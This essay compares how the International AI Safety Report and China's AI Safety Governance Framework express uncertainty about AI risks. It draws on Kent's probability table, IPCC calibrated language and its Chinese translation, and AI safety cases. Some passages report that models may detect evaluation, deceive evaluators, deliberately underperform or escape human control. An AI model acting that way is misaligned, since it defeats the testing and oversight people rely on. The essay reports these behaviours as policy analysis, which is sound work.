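# How Chinese and international AI risk documents express uncertainty, and what this implies for precaution

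## The documents and their authors

The International AI Safety Report and China's AI Safety Governance Framework are two series of documents about the harm that artificial intelligence may do and how to prevent it. Both began in 2024, and each has had a new edition every year since. The Report is a review of scientific research, written by independent experts at the request of about thirty governments. The Framework is guidance from a Chinese standards committee. The two treat uncertainty differently. The Report gives much of its space to what nobody yet knows, while the Framework lists risks, grades them and pairs them with countermeasures. Readers first need to know who wrote the texts, under what rules and for what use before they can judge whether this is a difference between China and the West, or whether it shows which side would act before it had proof of harm.

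General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images or operating a computer, while a narrow system does only one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The glossary that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attach to the latest edition of the Report defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Likelihood is that probability, expressed in words or numbers, and severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A harm can be likely but not severe, or severe but unlikely. Chatbots inventing legal citations is a common and mostly minor harm, while a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon would be a rare and enormous one. Calling both "serious risks" leaves unclear whether the likelihood or the severity is high.

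### The International AI Safety Report

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries represented there, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at the time. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the experts to summarising existing research and naming priorities for further research. They would produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

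The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out working rules in February 2024. The Chair picks the writers and has the final say on scope, content and wording. Governments and a few international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final version may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they have no veto. The writers should state clearly where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite. Because the field moves quickly, they may use high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed.

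The provisions on organisation and procedure formally covered only the first report and its interim version, but Bengio and colleagues describe much the same process for 2026. A team of more than thirty drafts the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the panel, to a group of senior advisers and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", and the panel gives technical feedback only. Officials at the UK's AI Security Institute share the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, and the British state owns the copyright. The writers still have full discretion over the content, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any government that supported it.

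The first publication, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024 and described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The 2025 edition has chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition leaves these out and covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. One reason for the narrower scope was to complement other efforts, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations (40 members, with Bengio as a co-chair, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page). Bengio and colleagues also chose the emerging risks because scientific understanding is thinnest there, which makes the "evidence dilemma" sharpest. This is their name for the choice between acting early on weak evidence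 and waiting for proof that may come too late. The second reason matters more for a comparison with China, because it means that some of the uncertainty in the 2026 edition comes from the choice of topics. A survey that also covered copyright and data protection would probably express less uncertainty, whoever wrote it.

"Western" is a poor label for the Report. China's government nominated a panel member, Yi Zeng of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is on the UK government's July 2025 list of *International AI Safety Report* panel members. Two of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, belongs to the writing group. All four also contributed to the previous edition (Bengio, 2025), which had a writer from the Hong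 Kong University of Science and Technology and listed the Chinese developer Zhipu among its industry reviewers. The 2026 list of reviewers includes no mainland Chinese company. The 2026 panel includes China's nominee but none from the United States, which had a nominee from its Department of Commerce in 2025.

That is a modest share of the work. One nominee among about thirty can comment on a sentence but not decide it, and the arrangement does not commit Beijing to any finding. The list of names does show that Chinese researchers helped write and check a text that states many gaps and disagreements. Anyone who attributes the Framework's wording to a national way of thinking has to account for their involvement.

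### The AI Safety Governance Framework

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) issued the Framework. It works under the Standardization Administration of China and drafts many of the country's technical standards for AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. (Singer also helped write the 2026 Report.) The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which ranks above TC260 and is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the drafting. According to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the first edition was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme that President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023, shortly before Bletchley.

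China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies for the second edition, whose acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer. The third edition had a similar mix of contributors. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second edition, describes the process behind the first as consensus-driven, with contributions from across the AI community. The preface to the third edition doesn't explain how the drafters settled disagreements, and a dissenting footnote, which the Report's rules allow, would look odd in such a text.

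The two series have come out in alternation, and the occasions differ:

| Date | Edition | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Report, interim version | AI Seoul Summit |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | China's national Cybersecurity Week |
| January 2025 | Report, first full edition | Ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | China's national Cybersecurity Week |
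| February 2026 | Report, second edition | Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | China's national Cybersecurity Week |

The 2026 Report considers evidence published before December 2025. Framework 3.0 appeared nine months after that cut-off, so it could cover later events.

All three editions follow the same plan, which the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) summarizes as classifying risks, responding to them with technical measures and governing them comprehensively. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its application, and the resulting risks to society at large. It then gives guidelines for developers, operators and users, followed by appendices on grading risks, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the principles of trustworthy AI.

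None of this is law. In announcing the second edition, the CAC called it a "technical document" of the committee, in Geopolitechs's translation. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third edition is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, and that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products.

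The Framework has its main effect through standards, in a process Sheehan and Singer describe. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which lists existing and future standards that would put the Framework into practice. By October of that year, some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were final and in force. The second edition introduced a new scheme for grading risks, and ten days after it came out TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would.

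The texts further down the route are more specific. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC), is a national standard on the data that developers use to train generative models. China finalised it in April 2025. TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which rank below standards. Its January 2026 draft, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, gives general guidance on applying AI safely, and the drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and two of the largest state-owned banks. These companies will be subject to the guidance they help write, so they have an interest in wording that an engineer can check.

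Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is written mainly for a domestic audience, based on its domestic launch event and the standards that followed the first edition. Some readers see it as diplomacy because of its link to Xi's initiative, its official English translation and its calls for international cooperation. Sheehan and Singer's judgement seems right, and it makes the text more valuable as evidence, because Chinese ministries and developers may have to act on it. A document written mainly for foreign readers could list catastrophic risks without anyone having to act on them.

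### Anquan: safety and security

The word translated as "safety" in the Framework's title, *anquan* (安全), also means "security". English roughly separates the two, using safety for accidents and unintended harm and security for attackers and threats to the state. On the title page of Framework 3.0, *anquan* is translated as "Safety" in the document's name and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Translators have used both words for the title itself. The lawyer Liza Mark called the first edition the "AI Security Governance Framework" (Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*). The policy slogan that Chinese officials pair with AI growth, "development and security", also uses *anquan*.

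The translation matters because, as Sheehan and Singer note, the word blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad with a much wider range of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content. Framework 3.0 accordingly has entries for models that make things up, leaks of personal data, training data that leads a model to output illegal information, and AI that escapes human control. A laboratory can measure how often a model invents facts, but whether a given text is illegal depends on the law, and better evidence about the model would not settle it. When an entry has no estimate of likelihood, the drafters may not have known the likelihood, or they may never have thought of the matter as one of probability.

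### Genre or country

People read a scientific synthesis to find out how good the evidence is, and the Report's rules require its writers to tell them. Officials and engineers who use a standards roadmap need to know what to guard against and with which controls. Once a committee has listed a risk, a page on the quality of the evidence doesn't help them much.

Both documents, for example, discuss models that notice when someone is testing them. The Report by Bengio and colleagues treats this as a trend that weakens the evidence from tests. It says the behaviour has become more common since the previous edition, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release. Framework 3.0 lists the behaviour as one of many risks, in an entry on models that depart from what their developers expect, and gives safeguards for the whole class of risks in the next chapter. The entry says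 that a model may deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. A boxed note adds, based on unspecified industry reports, that some models have deliberately performed worse once they detected that they were being evaluated. The two documents agree about the phenomenon, but neither passage gives a probability.

A like-for-like comparison would pair each document with one of the same type. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also guidance without legal force that may feed into standards and rules. The Report would be better compared with a Chinese scientific assessment of advanced models. If American standards-writers also list risks without stating how strong the evidence is, or if Chinese scientists do state it, then nationality explains less of the difference than the usual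 comparison suggests.

Genre explains only part of how the documents differ. Framework 3.0 includes among its supply-chain risks the charge that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the global AI supply chain. That is a government's grievance, and it would be unlikely to survive review by the nominees of thirty governments. The choice of genre is also partly political. Geopolitechs reads the yearly editions as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI while it holds back from new binding law, and a roadmap suits that purpose better than a literature review would. The governments at Bletchley asked for a synthesis and ruled out recommendations from the start, so the Report can describe the evidence dilemma in detail but cannot recommend how a government should resolve it.

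## Likelihood, confidence and how other fields state them

Neither the Report nor the Framework gives a probability that a model will hide its abilities from its testers. An official would learn little from a probability alone, because the same number can be based on strong or weak evidence. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence supports a statement, and it is separate from how probable the event is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is very high because anyone can check it with a few thousand tosses. If one expert guesses that a hazard nobody has yet observed has a 50% chance of causing an accident within ten years, the likelihood is the same but the confidence is very low.

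Another thousand tosses would leave the probability of heads at 50%, but one good experiment might move the expert's estimate to 10% or 90%. Suppose the accident would cost 100 units and a safeguard costing 30 would prevent it. At 50% the expected loss is 50, so a government that must decide today should buy the safeguard, however weak the evidence behind the estimate. Now suppose the government can first run a free study that is equally likely to put the probability at 10% or 90%. At 10% it would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of 10; at 90% it would buy the safeguard for 30. Its average cost falls from 30 to 20, so the study is worth 10 units, provided the accident doesn't happen while the study is running. A study would be worth nothing for a risk as well understood as the coin toss. Low confidence is a reason to look for evidence, but not in itself a reason to leave the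 hazard unaddressed in the meantime.

### Kent's table of odds

Most official documents express likelihood in words, which readers easily misunderstand. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the head of the State Department's planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

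Kent and a colleague drew up a table with five bands: almost certain (about 93%), probable (75%), chances about even (50%), probably not (30%) and almost certainly not (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They dropped an earlier version with eleven phrases because the intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. "Possible" has no band. Kent wanted analysts to keep it for important events they could not give odds for, and he counted "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms. Under this rule, a statement that a model "may" deceive its evaluators does not indicate how likely the deception is.

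Kent's table never became compulsory. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", preferred the freedom of ordinary speech. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions.

### The IPCC's two scales

Kent's table covers only likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that has assessed climate research since 1988, has a separate scale for confidence. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its rules, and IPCC authors also followed the note for the sixth assessment. Both scales use calibrated language, meaning words that authors use only with a published, fixed meaning.

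Authors first weigh the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding and rate it as limited, medium or robust. They then rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, and confidence rises towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high. Confidence has five levels, which are very low, low, medium, high and very high. No formula converts a cell into a level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same cell. Confidence is not a percentage, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability.

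The likelihood scale assigns a probability range to each of seven phrases. The table below adds the Chinese terms and their word-for-word translations. The terms come from *气候变化2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the official Chinese version of an IPCC summary.

| IPCC term | Probability | Official Chinese term | Word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 几乎确定 | almost certain |
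| Very likely | 90–100% | 很可能 | very possible |
| Likely | 66–100% | 可能 | possible, may |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 或许可能 | perhaps possible |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 不可能 | impossible |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 很不可能 | very impossible |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 几乎不可能 | almost impossible |

The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. How much authors know about a quantity, such as the future height of the sea, decides which scale they use:

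| What the authors know | What they state |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, poorly understood or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only, with no confidence level |
| Its direction, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| Its order of magnitude | The same, plus confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the estimate |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
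| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, which needs high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, including the extremes where possible, again with high or very high confidence |

The IPCC's rules would not allow a number for an expert's guess about a novel hazard. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Authors would instead have to report limited evidence and explain what the answer depends on. They could give a coin toss a 50% probability without stating their confidence, because they may omit the confidence level when it is high or very high. Readers of an IPCC report can therefore take a "likely" with no stated confidence level as well supported, but they can't do so in a document without such rules.

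Two further instructions would suit writing about AI. When one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. "If a model escaped control, the damage would be great" may deserve high confidence even if there is little evidence that one will escape. Authors must also include a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that shows how they got from the evidence to the rating.

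The 2021 summary (Allan et al.) uses both scales in its finding on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper. Planners can see from this that the evidence is weaker for the upper end, where the damage would be greatest.

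### What readers make of the words

Giving probability phrases fixed meanings helps only if readers know those meanings. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a 2014 study by Budescu and three colleagues, which covered 25 samples and 17 languages and had almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each one conveyed. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended.

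The study also tested a remedy by randomly assigning people to one of two formats. One group saw the sentences with the IPCC's conversion table, as in the reports. The other saw the numerical range beside the phrase every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". With the table alone, only about 19% of estimates for "very likely" and 16% for "very unlikely" fell within the official range. Adding the numbers to the sentence, a small change, roughly doubled these shares to about 37% and 32%. It also made readings more similar across languages, though most estimates still fell outside the official range.

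Readers misjudge the IPCC's probability phrases partly because of the ranges the IPCC assigns to them. Budescu argues that its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than what people ordinarily mean by those phrases. He and other colleagues derived new cut-off points from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's. He recommends new thresholds that don't overlap and a numerical range next to every phrase.

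*Lost in translation* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) compared how Chinese and British readers interpret the IPCC's seven likelihood phrases. In the first study, 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong saw each phrase alone, in their own language, and gave the number that best fitted it when used by an expert about a future event. The Chinese students' median for 可能 ("likely") was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". Their median was 70% for "very likely" and 86.5% for "virtually certain". Only 37% of the London students and 6% of the Chinese students gave numbers that put the seven phrases in the IPCC's order.

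The second study used park visitors, 80 in London and 105 in Jinan. The Chinese medians for the two "likely" phrases stayed the same as in the first study, and the median for "virtually certain" fell to 80%. The difference between the two groups was less clear than before. Chinese visitors read "very unlikely" more accurately than British visitors did, and the overall difference in how far estimates were from 50% was only of borderline significance after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. The participants had no conversion table or climate context, and Harris and colleagues do not separate the effect of culture from that of translation. Their results are good evidence that the Chinese scale works badly at its upper end, but not that Chinese readers think less clearly about probability.

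### The scale in Chinese

Translation explains part of the problem. The IPCC's Chinese term for "unlikely", 不可能, is the ordinary word for "impossible", and 51% of the students in Shandong gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues called this a plain error and used 不大可能 ("not very likely") for the rest of their analysis. Eight years later, the mistake was still in the official summary. The IPCC judges that warming is unlikely to exceed 2 °C this century in the low-emissions scenario, which leaves a chance of up to one in three. A Chinese reader who skips the footnote on terminology will read that exceeding 2 °C is impossible. The translation also puts two terms in the wrong order, because "almost impossible" (0–1%) sounds more likely than "impossible" (0–33%).

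The Chinese term for "likely", 可能, has the opposite problem, because it is also the everyday word for "may" and "possible". Harris and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lau and Ranyard in which Chinese speakers used it for probabilities from 20% to 95%. When the 2021 summary reports that rainfall over land has "likely" increased since 1950, the Chinese sentence can just as well mean that it may have.

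A translator who finds 可能 in a Chinese document on AI has to choose between "may" and "likely", and an English reader comparing it with other texts could mistake that choice for the drafters' own estimate. Numbers avoid the problem, which is why Harris and colleagues want them beside every such phrase.

### Objections to calibrated language

Numbers and fixed phrases can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language a "bogus precision", and Budescu notes that most people avoid exact figures for a similar reason. The IPCC addresses this by using wide ranges and allowing a likelihood only where confidence is high. The approach is sound in principle, but authors apply the rules unevenly. Janzwood's study of three IPCC special reports, *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the differences between the scales remain unclear and that critics found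 them inconsistently applied in the fifth assessment. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. It recommends basing them on systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a set method. That would be harder for AI, because the systems change faster than comparable studies can accumulate.

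A second complaint came from *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007), which argued that the IPCC's search for agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes, whose numbers then stuck in policymakers' minds, and away from more extreme possibilities. A reply in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the paper's statements misleading and disputed that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level. Mastrandrea and colleagues later warned more generally that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

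The dispute over sea level concerned the kind of outcome that matters most for precaution. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, recounts how the fourth assessment left rapid ice-sheet flow out of its estimates and merely noted the omission. A levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the top. The 2010 note encourages authors to describe such extremes, and it reserves low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern", so a severe but poorly understood outcome can still appear. Even so, some authors leave contentious findings out of the IPCC's summaries because they expect debate when governments approve the text sentence by sentence. In 2021, according to the chapter, the Saudi delegation repeatedly challenged statements that lacked calibrated terms or numbers. Herrando-Pérez (2019) likewise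 argues that openness about uncertainty makes the IPCC's reporting conservative.

The political part of this objection applies less to the Report, because its government nominees can comment but have no veto. The scientific part applies fully. Evidence on many severe AI risks is limited and experts disagree, so an author who followed IPCC guidance strictly would give no likelihood. That would be honest, but an official could easily read the missing likelihood as reassurance.

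### Confidence in AI safety cases

AI developers face the same problem when they decide whether to release a model. They can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its conclusion is usually an unqualified claim, such as that releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers separately state how confident they are in the claim. The paper gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day with 95% confidence because 19 out of 20 of their past sunny forecasts were right.

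Unlike the IPCC, Barrett and colleagues treat confidence as a probability, the degree of belief that the argument supports its claim. They can therefore calculate how confidence in a safety case depends on confidence in its components. Their example is a small fragment of a safety case on cyber misuse, with seven components that must all hold and that they treat as independent. To have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% in each, confidence in the whole would be about 70%. A complete case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such levels where the components include judgements about future events, although several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

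To estimate the numbers for the components, Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants estimate separately and then revise their answers after seeing the others'. Other people can repeat the procedure, which is an advantage over private judgement. Repeatability doesn't make the estimates accurate, since models with similar training may share the same mistakes. The forecaster's 95% comes from a long record of sunny and rainy days, and nobody has such a record for new and catastrophic harms. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish and put more weight on the process, because searching for doubts improves the case.

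They also describe how writers on risk must trade the strength of a claim against their confidence in it. A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, but with little confidence. Or it can claim, with more confidence, that the probability of harm above a certain number of lives or dollars is no more than some percentage. This weaker claim is more useful to an official because it gives a likelihood and a severity that others can dispute, and leaves confidence to be stated separately.

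Readers can compare AI risk documents from any country or genre by asking four questions about each. If a document leaves a question unanswered, that does not mean its writers think a harm is unlikely or mild.

1. Do the writers state how likely the harm is, in numbers or in words with a published meaning? "May" and 可能 do not count by themselves.
2. Do they state how severe it would be, separately from how likely it is?
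3. Do they state their confidence, including how good the evidence is and how far experts agree?
4. What kind of evidence do they give: measurements, recorded incidents, theory, expert judgement or none?

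## How the International AI Safety Report states uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report has no equivalent of the IPCC's two scales for likelihood and confidence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define no levels of either in the executive summary, introduction or glossary. The glossary has entries for "risk", "hazard" and "probabilistic", but none for "likely" or "confidence". The Report states uncertainty explicitly, often at length, but not in calibrated terms.

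The International AI Safety Report uses "likely" for a forecast (general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks"), for an estimate of the present (the share of people using AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is "likely" below 10%) and for a guess about something a company has not disclosed (OpenAI "likely" used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5). Under the IPCC's rules, each would mean a probability of at least 66%. In the Report, "likely" could mean 55% or 95%, and readers can't tell whether it means the same thing in all three cases.

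The 2026 edition also often uses the phrases "most experts agree" and "experts disagree", usually without a count or survey to support them. Its chapter on risk management describes several ways to put numbers on uncertain judgements, including the Delphi method and probabilistic risk assessment. The report presents these as tools for people who manage AI risks and doesn't apply them to its own findings.

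### Changes in wording since 2024

The interim first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), made the most modest claims. It warned that "in many cases the report does not put forward confident views" because scientists were still forming a consensus, and it left policymakers to decide how cautious to be about risks that "remain ambiguous". It also had a page near the end headed "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a page in its contents, and both put disagreements in the running text.

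In the January 2025 edition, Bengio sorted harms by how well researchers had established them. Scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs and privacy violations were "already well established", while evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "gradually emerging". The edition was also restructured to highlight evidence gaps, a practice that therefore predates the 2026 edition. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and some statements were out of date by publication because OpenAI had since announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

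Shorter updates are now published between editions. The first, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out in October 2025 and has one figure that looks calibrated. It cites a prediction by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective. The wording and the range are the agency's, and the Report does not use that scale itself. Despite the word "confidence", the percentage is a likelihood.

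The wording on two of the most severe risks has changed with each publication:

| Published | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose the risk; future threats "hard to rule out" | Experts disagree about how plausible it is and when it might happen |
| January 2025 | Systems have "some ability" to give instructions; one company raised its risk rating from "low" to "medium" | Some experts find it implausible, some likely, and some see a "modest-likelihood risk" |
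| October 2025 | Systems "could soon assist" users; the evidence is "limited and contested" | "Significant uncertainty" about how often models would mislead evaluators outside the laboratory |
| February 2026 | Developers "could not exclude" that new models would help novices | Some experts find it implausible, others "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention |

On biological weapons, the International AI Safety Report first emphasized the lack of strong evidence for the risk, and later the lack of evidence against it. A researcher who thought there was a one-in-five chance that a model would really help a novice could agree with both statements, but an official would probably find the first reassuring and the second alarming. The evidence did grow stronger over the two years between them, but the wording doesn't show by how much.

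The International AI Safety Report's 2026 wording on loss of control is less informative than its 2025 wording. The 2025 report stated that some experts thought loss of control was likely within "the next several years". The 2026 summary of expert opinion mentions neither that period nor these experts, and does not explain why.

### Evidence gaps

Sections of the 2026 edition include passages called "Evidence gaps", which state what researchers don't know and usually why. These gaps need different remedies. For example, nobody has reliable statistics on fraud and extortion with AI-generated content, partly because victims are embarrassed to report it, and better surveys would help a good deal. Outsiders also know little about how companies train their most advanced models, a gap the companies could fill now by publishing what they know.

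Other gaps are harder to close. Researchers who study whether AI weakens people's autonomy have no agreed definition of autonomy, so they can't yet say what they should measure. Researchers who study loss of control can't test the dangerous systems, because those systems don't exist. Experiments can show what today's models do, but not whether much more capable ones would behave the same way.

A government that is thinking of waiting for better evidence needs to know how soon research could close each gap in the evidence and how much an answer would change its decision. The International AI Safety Report doesn't rank the gaps by either measure.

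### Kinds of evidence

The introduction to the 2026 edition sorts risks by the kind of evidence behind them. Harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity have "robust empirical evidence". Evidence on other risks, especially those that depend on future capabilities, comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. This is the closest the Report comes to the IPCC's ratings of evidence, which also use the word "robust", but it doesn't rate each finding.

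Individual sections of the International AI Safety Report often distinguish clearly between what is established and what is uncertain. The report gives solid experimental evidence that AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. The evidence from the real world is thin, and use for manipulation there is documented but not widespread. A table on cyberattacks separates the question of whether a type of attack became more common between 2024 and 2025 from the question of whether AI was involved.

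Laboratory results need care because tests before release don't reliably predict how a system behaves in use, a problem the Report calls the "evaluation gap". The 2026 edition cites a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable models.

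The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk in its reference list beside any source that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. This is useful because companies have an interest in the results, but the asterisk doesn't measure quality. Companies also have the best access to their own models, and some of the most informative tests in the section on biological weapons have an asterisk.

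### Forecasts to 2030

The 2026 edition includes numerical forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. In one of the institute's studies, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also expected only limited use of self-driving vehicles by then.

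The International AI Safety Report refers to a survey of experts and gives the median estimate, but it doesn't state how many experts took part, how the Institute chose them or how far apart their answers were. The spread matters for planning because a median of 75% could come from experts who nearly all answered between 70% and 80%, or from a group whose answers ran from 30% to 95%.

The Report gives figures from a pilot study on whether the next few years could include a two-year period with as much AI progress as 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects (this must be the superforecasters' figure, as the specialists were already at 20%). These figures show how far the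 groups disagreed and one thing that would change a forecaster's estimate, whereas the Report usually says only that "experts disagree".

Readers can check the mathematics forecast against later results. The best systems solved under 2% of the whole benchmark when it came out in 2024, and GPT-5 had reached about 25% by late 2025. The chapter also says more generally that experts expect progress in problem-solving to continue, a statement that would be much harder to prove wrong.

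Other figures in the chapter extend past trends. In late 2025, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person about half an hour, with an 80% success rate, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, seven more doublings would take until January 2030 and bring the length to 0.5 × 2⁷ = 64 hours, or eight working days, which fits the Report's projection of tasks lasting several days. The projection assumes the trend continues, and Bengio and colleagues give no probability that it will. They also warn that 80% success is too low for much professional work and that the test tasks are tidier than real ones.

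Small differences in assumptions about growth can lead to very different forecasts. The chapter's opening summary gives a 125-fold increase by 2030 in the computing power used to train the largest models, while the text a few pages later gives about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Both figures seem to assume fivefold growth a year, over three years for the first (5³ = 125) and five for the second (5⁵ = 3,125). The Report also gives a range of two to six times a year for improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, which compounds to between 16 and about 1,300 times over four years. It doesn't attach a probability to this range, so readers can't tell how likely values near either end are.

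### The four OECD scenarios

Alongside the forecasts, the report presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. For each scenario, the OECD drew on experts and published evidence to describe what AI systems could do, how they would reach those capabilities and which earlier technology followed a similar path.

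| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How it could happen | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of much human help | Current methods reach their limits or investment falls | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that remember, plan and correct some errors | Current methods bring smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
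| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Larger training runs and new algorithms | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at cognitive work | Breakthroughs, with AI speeding up AI research | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

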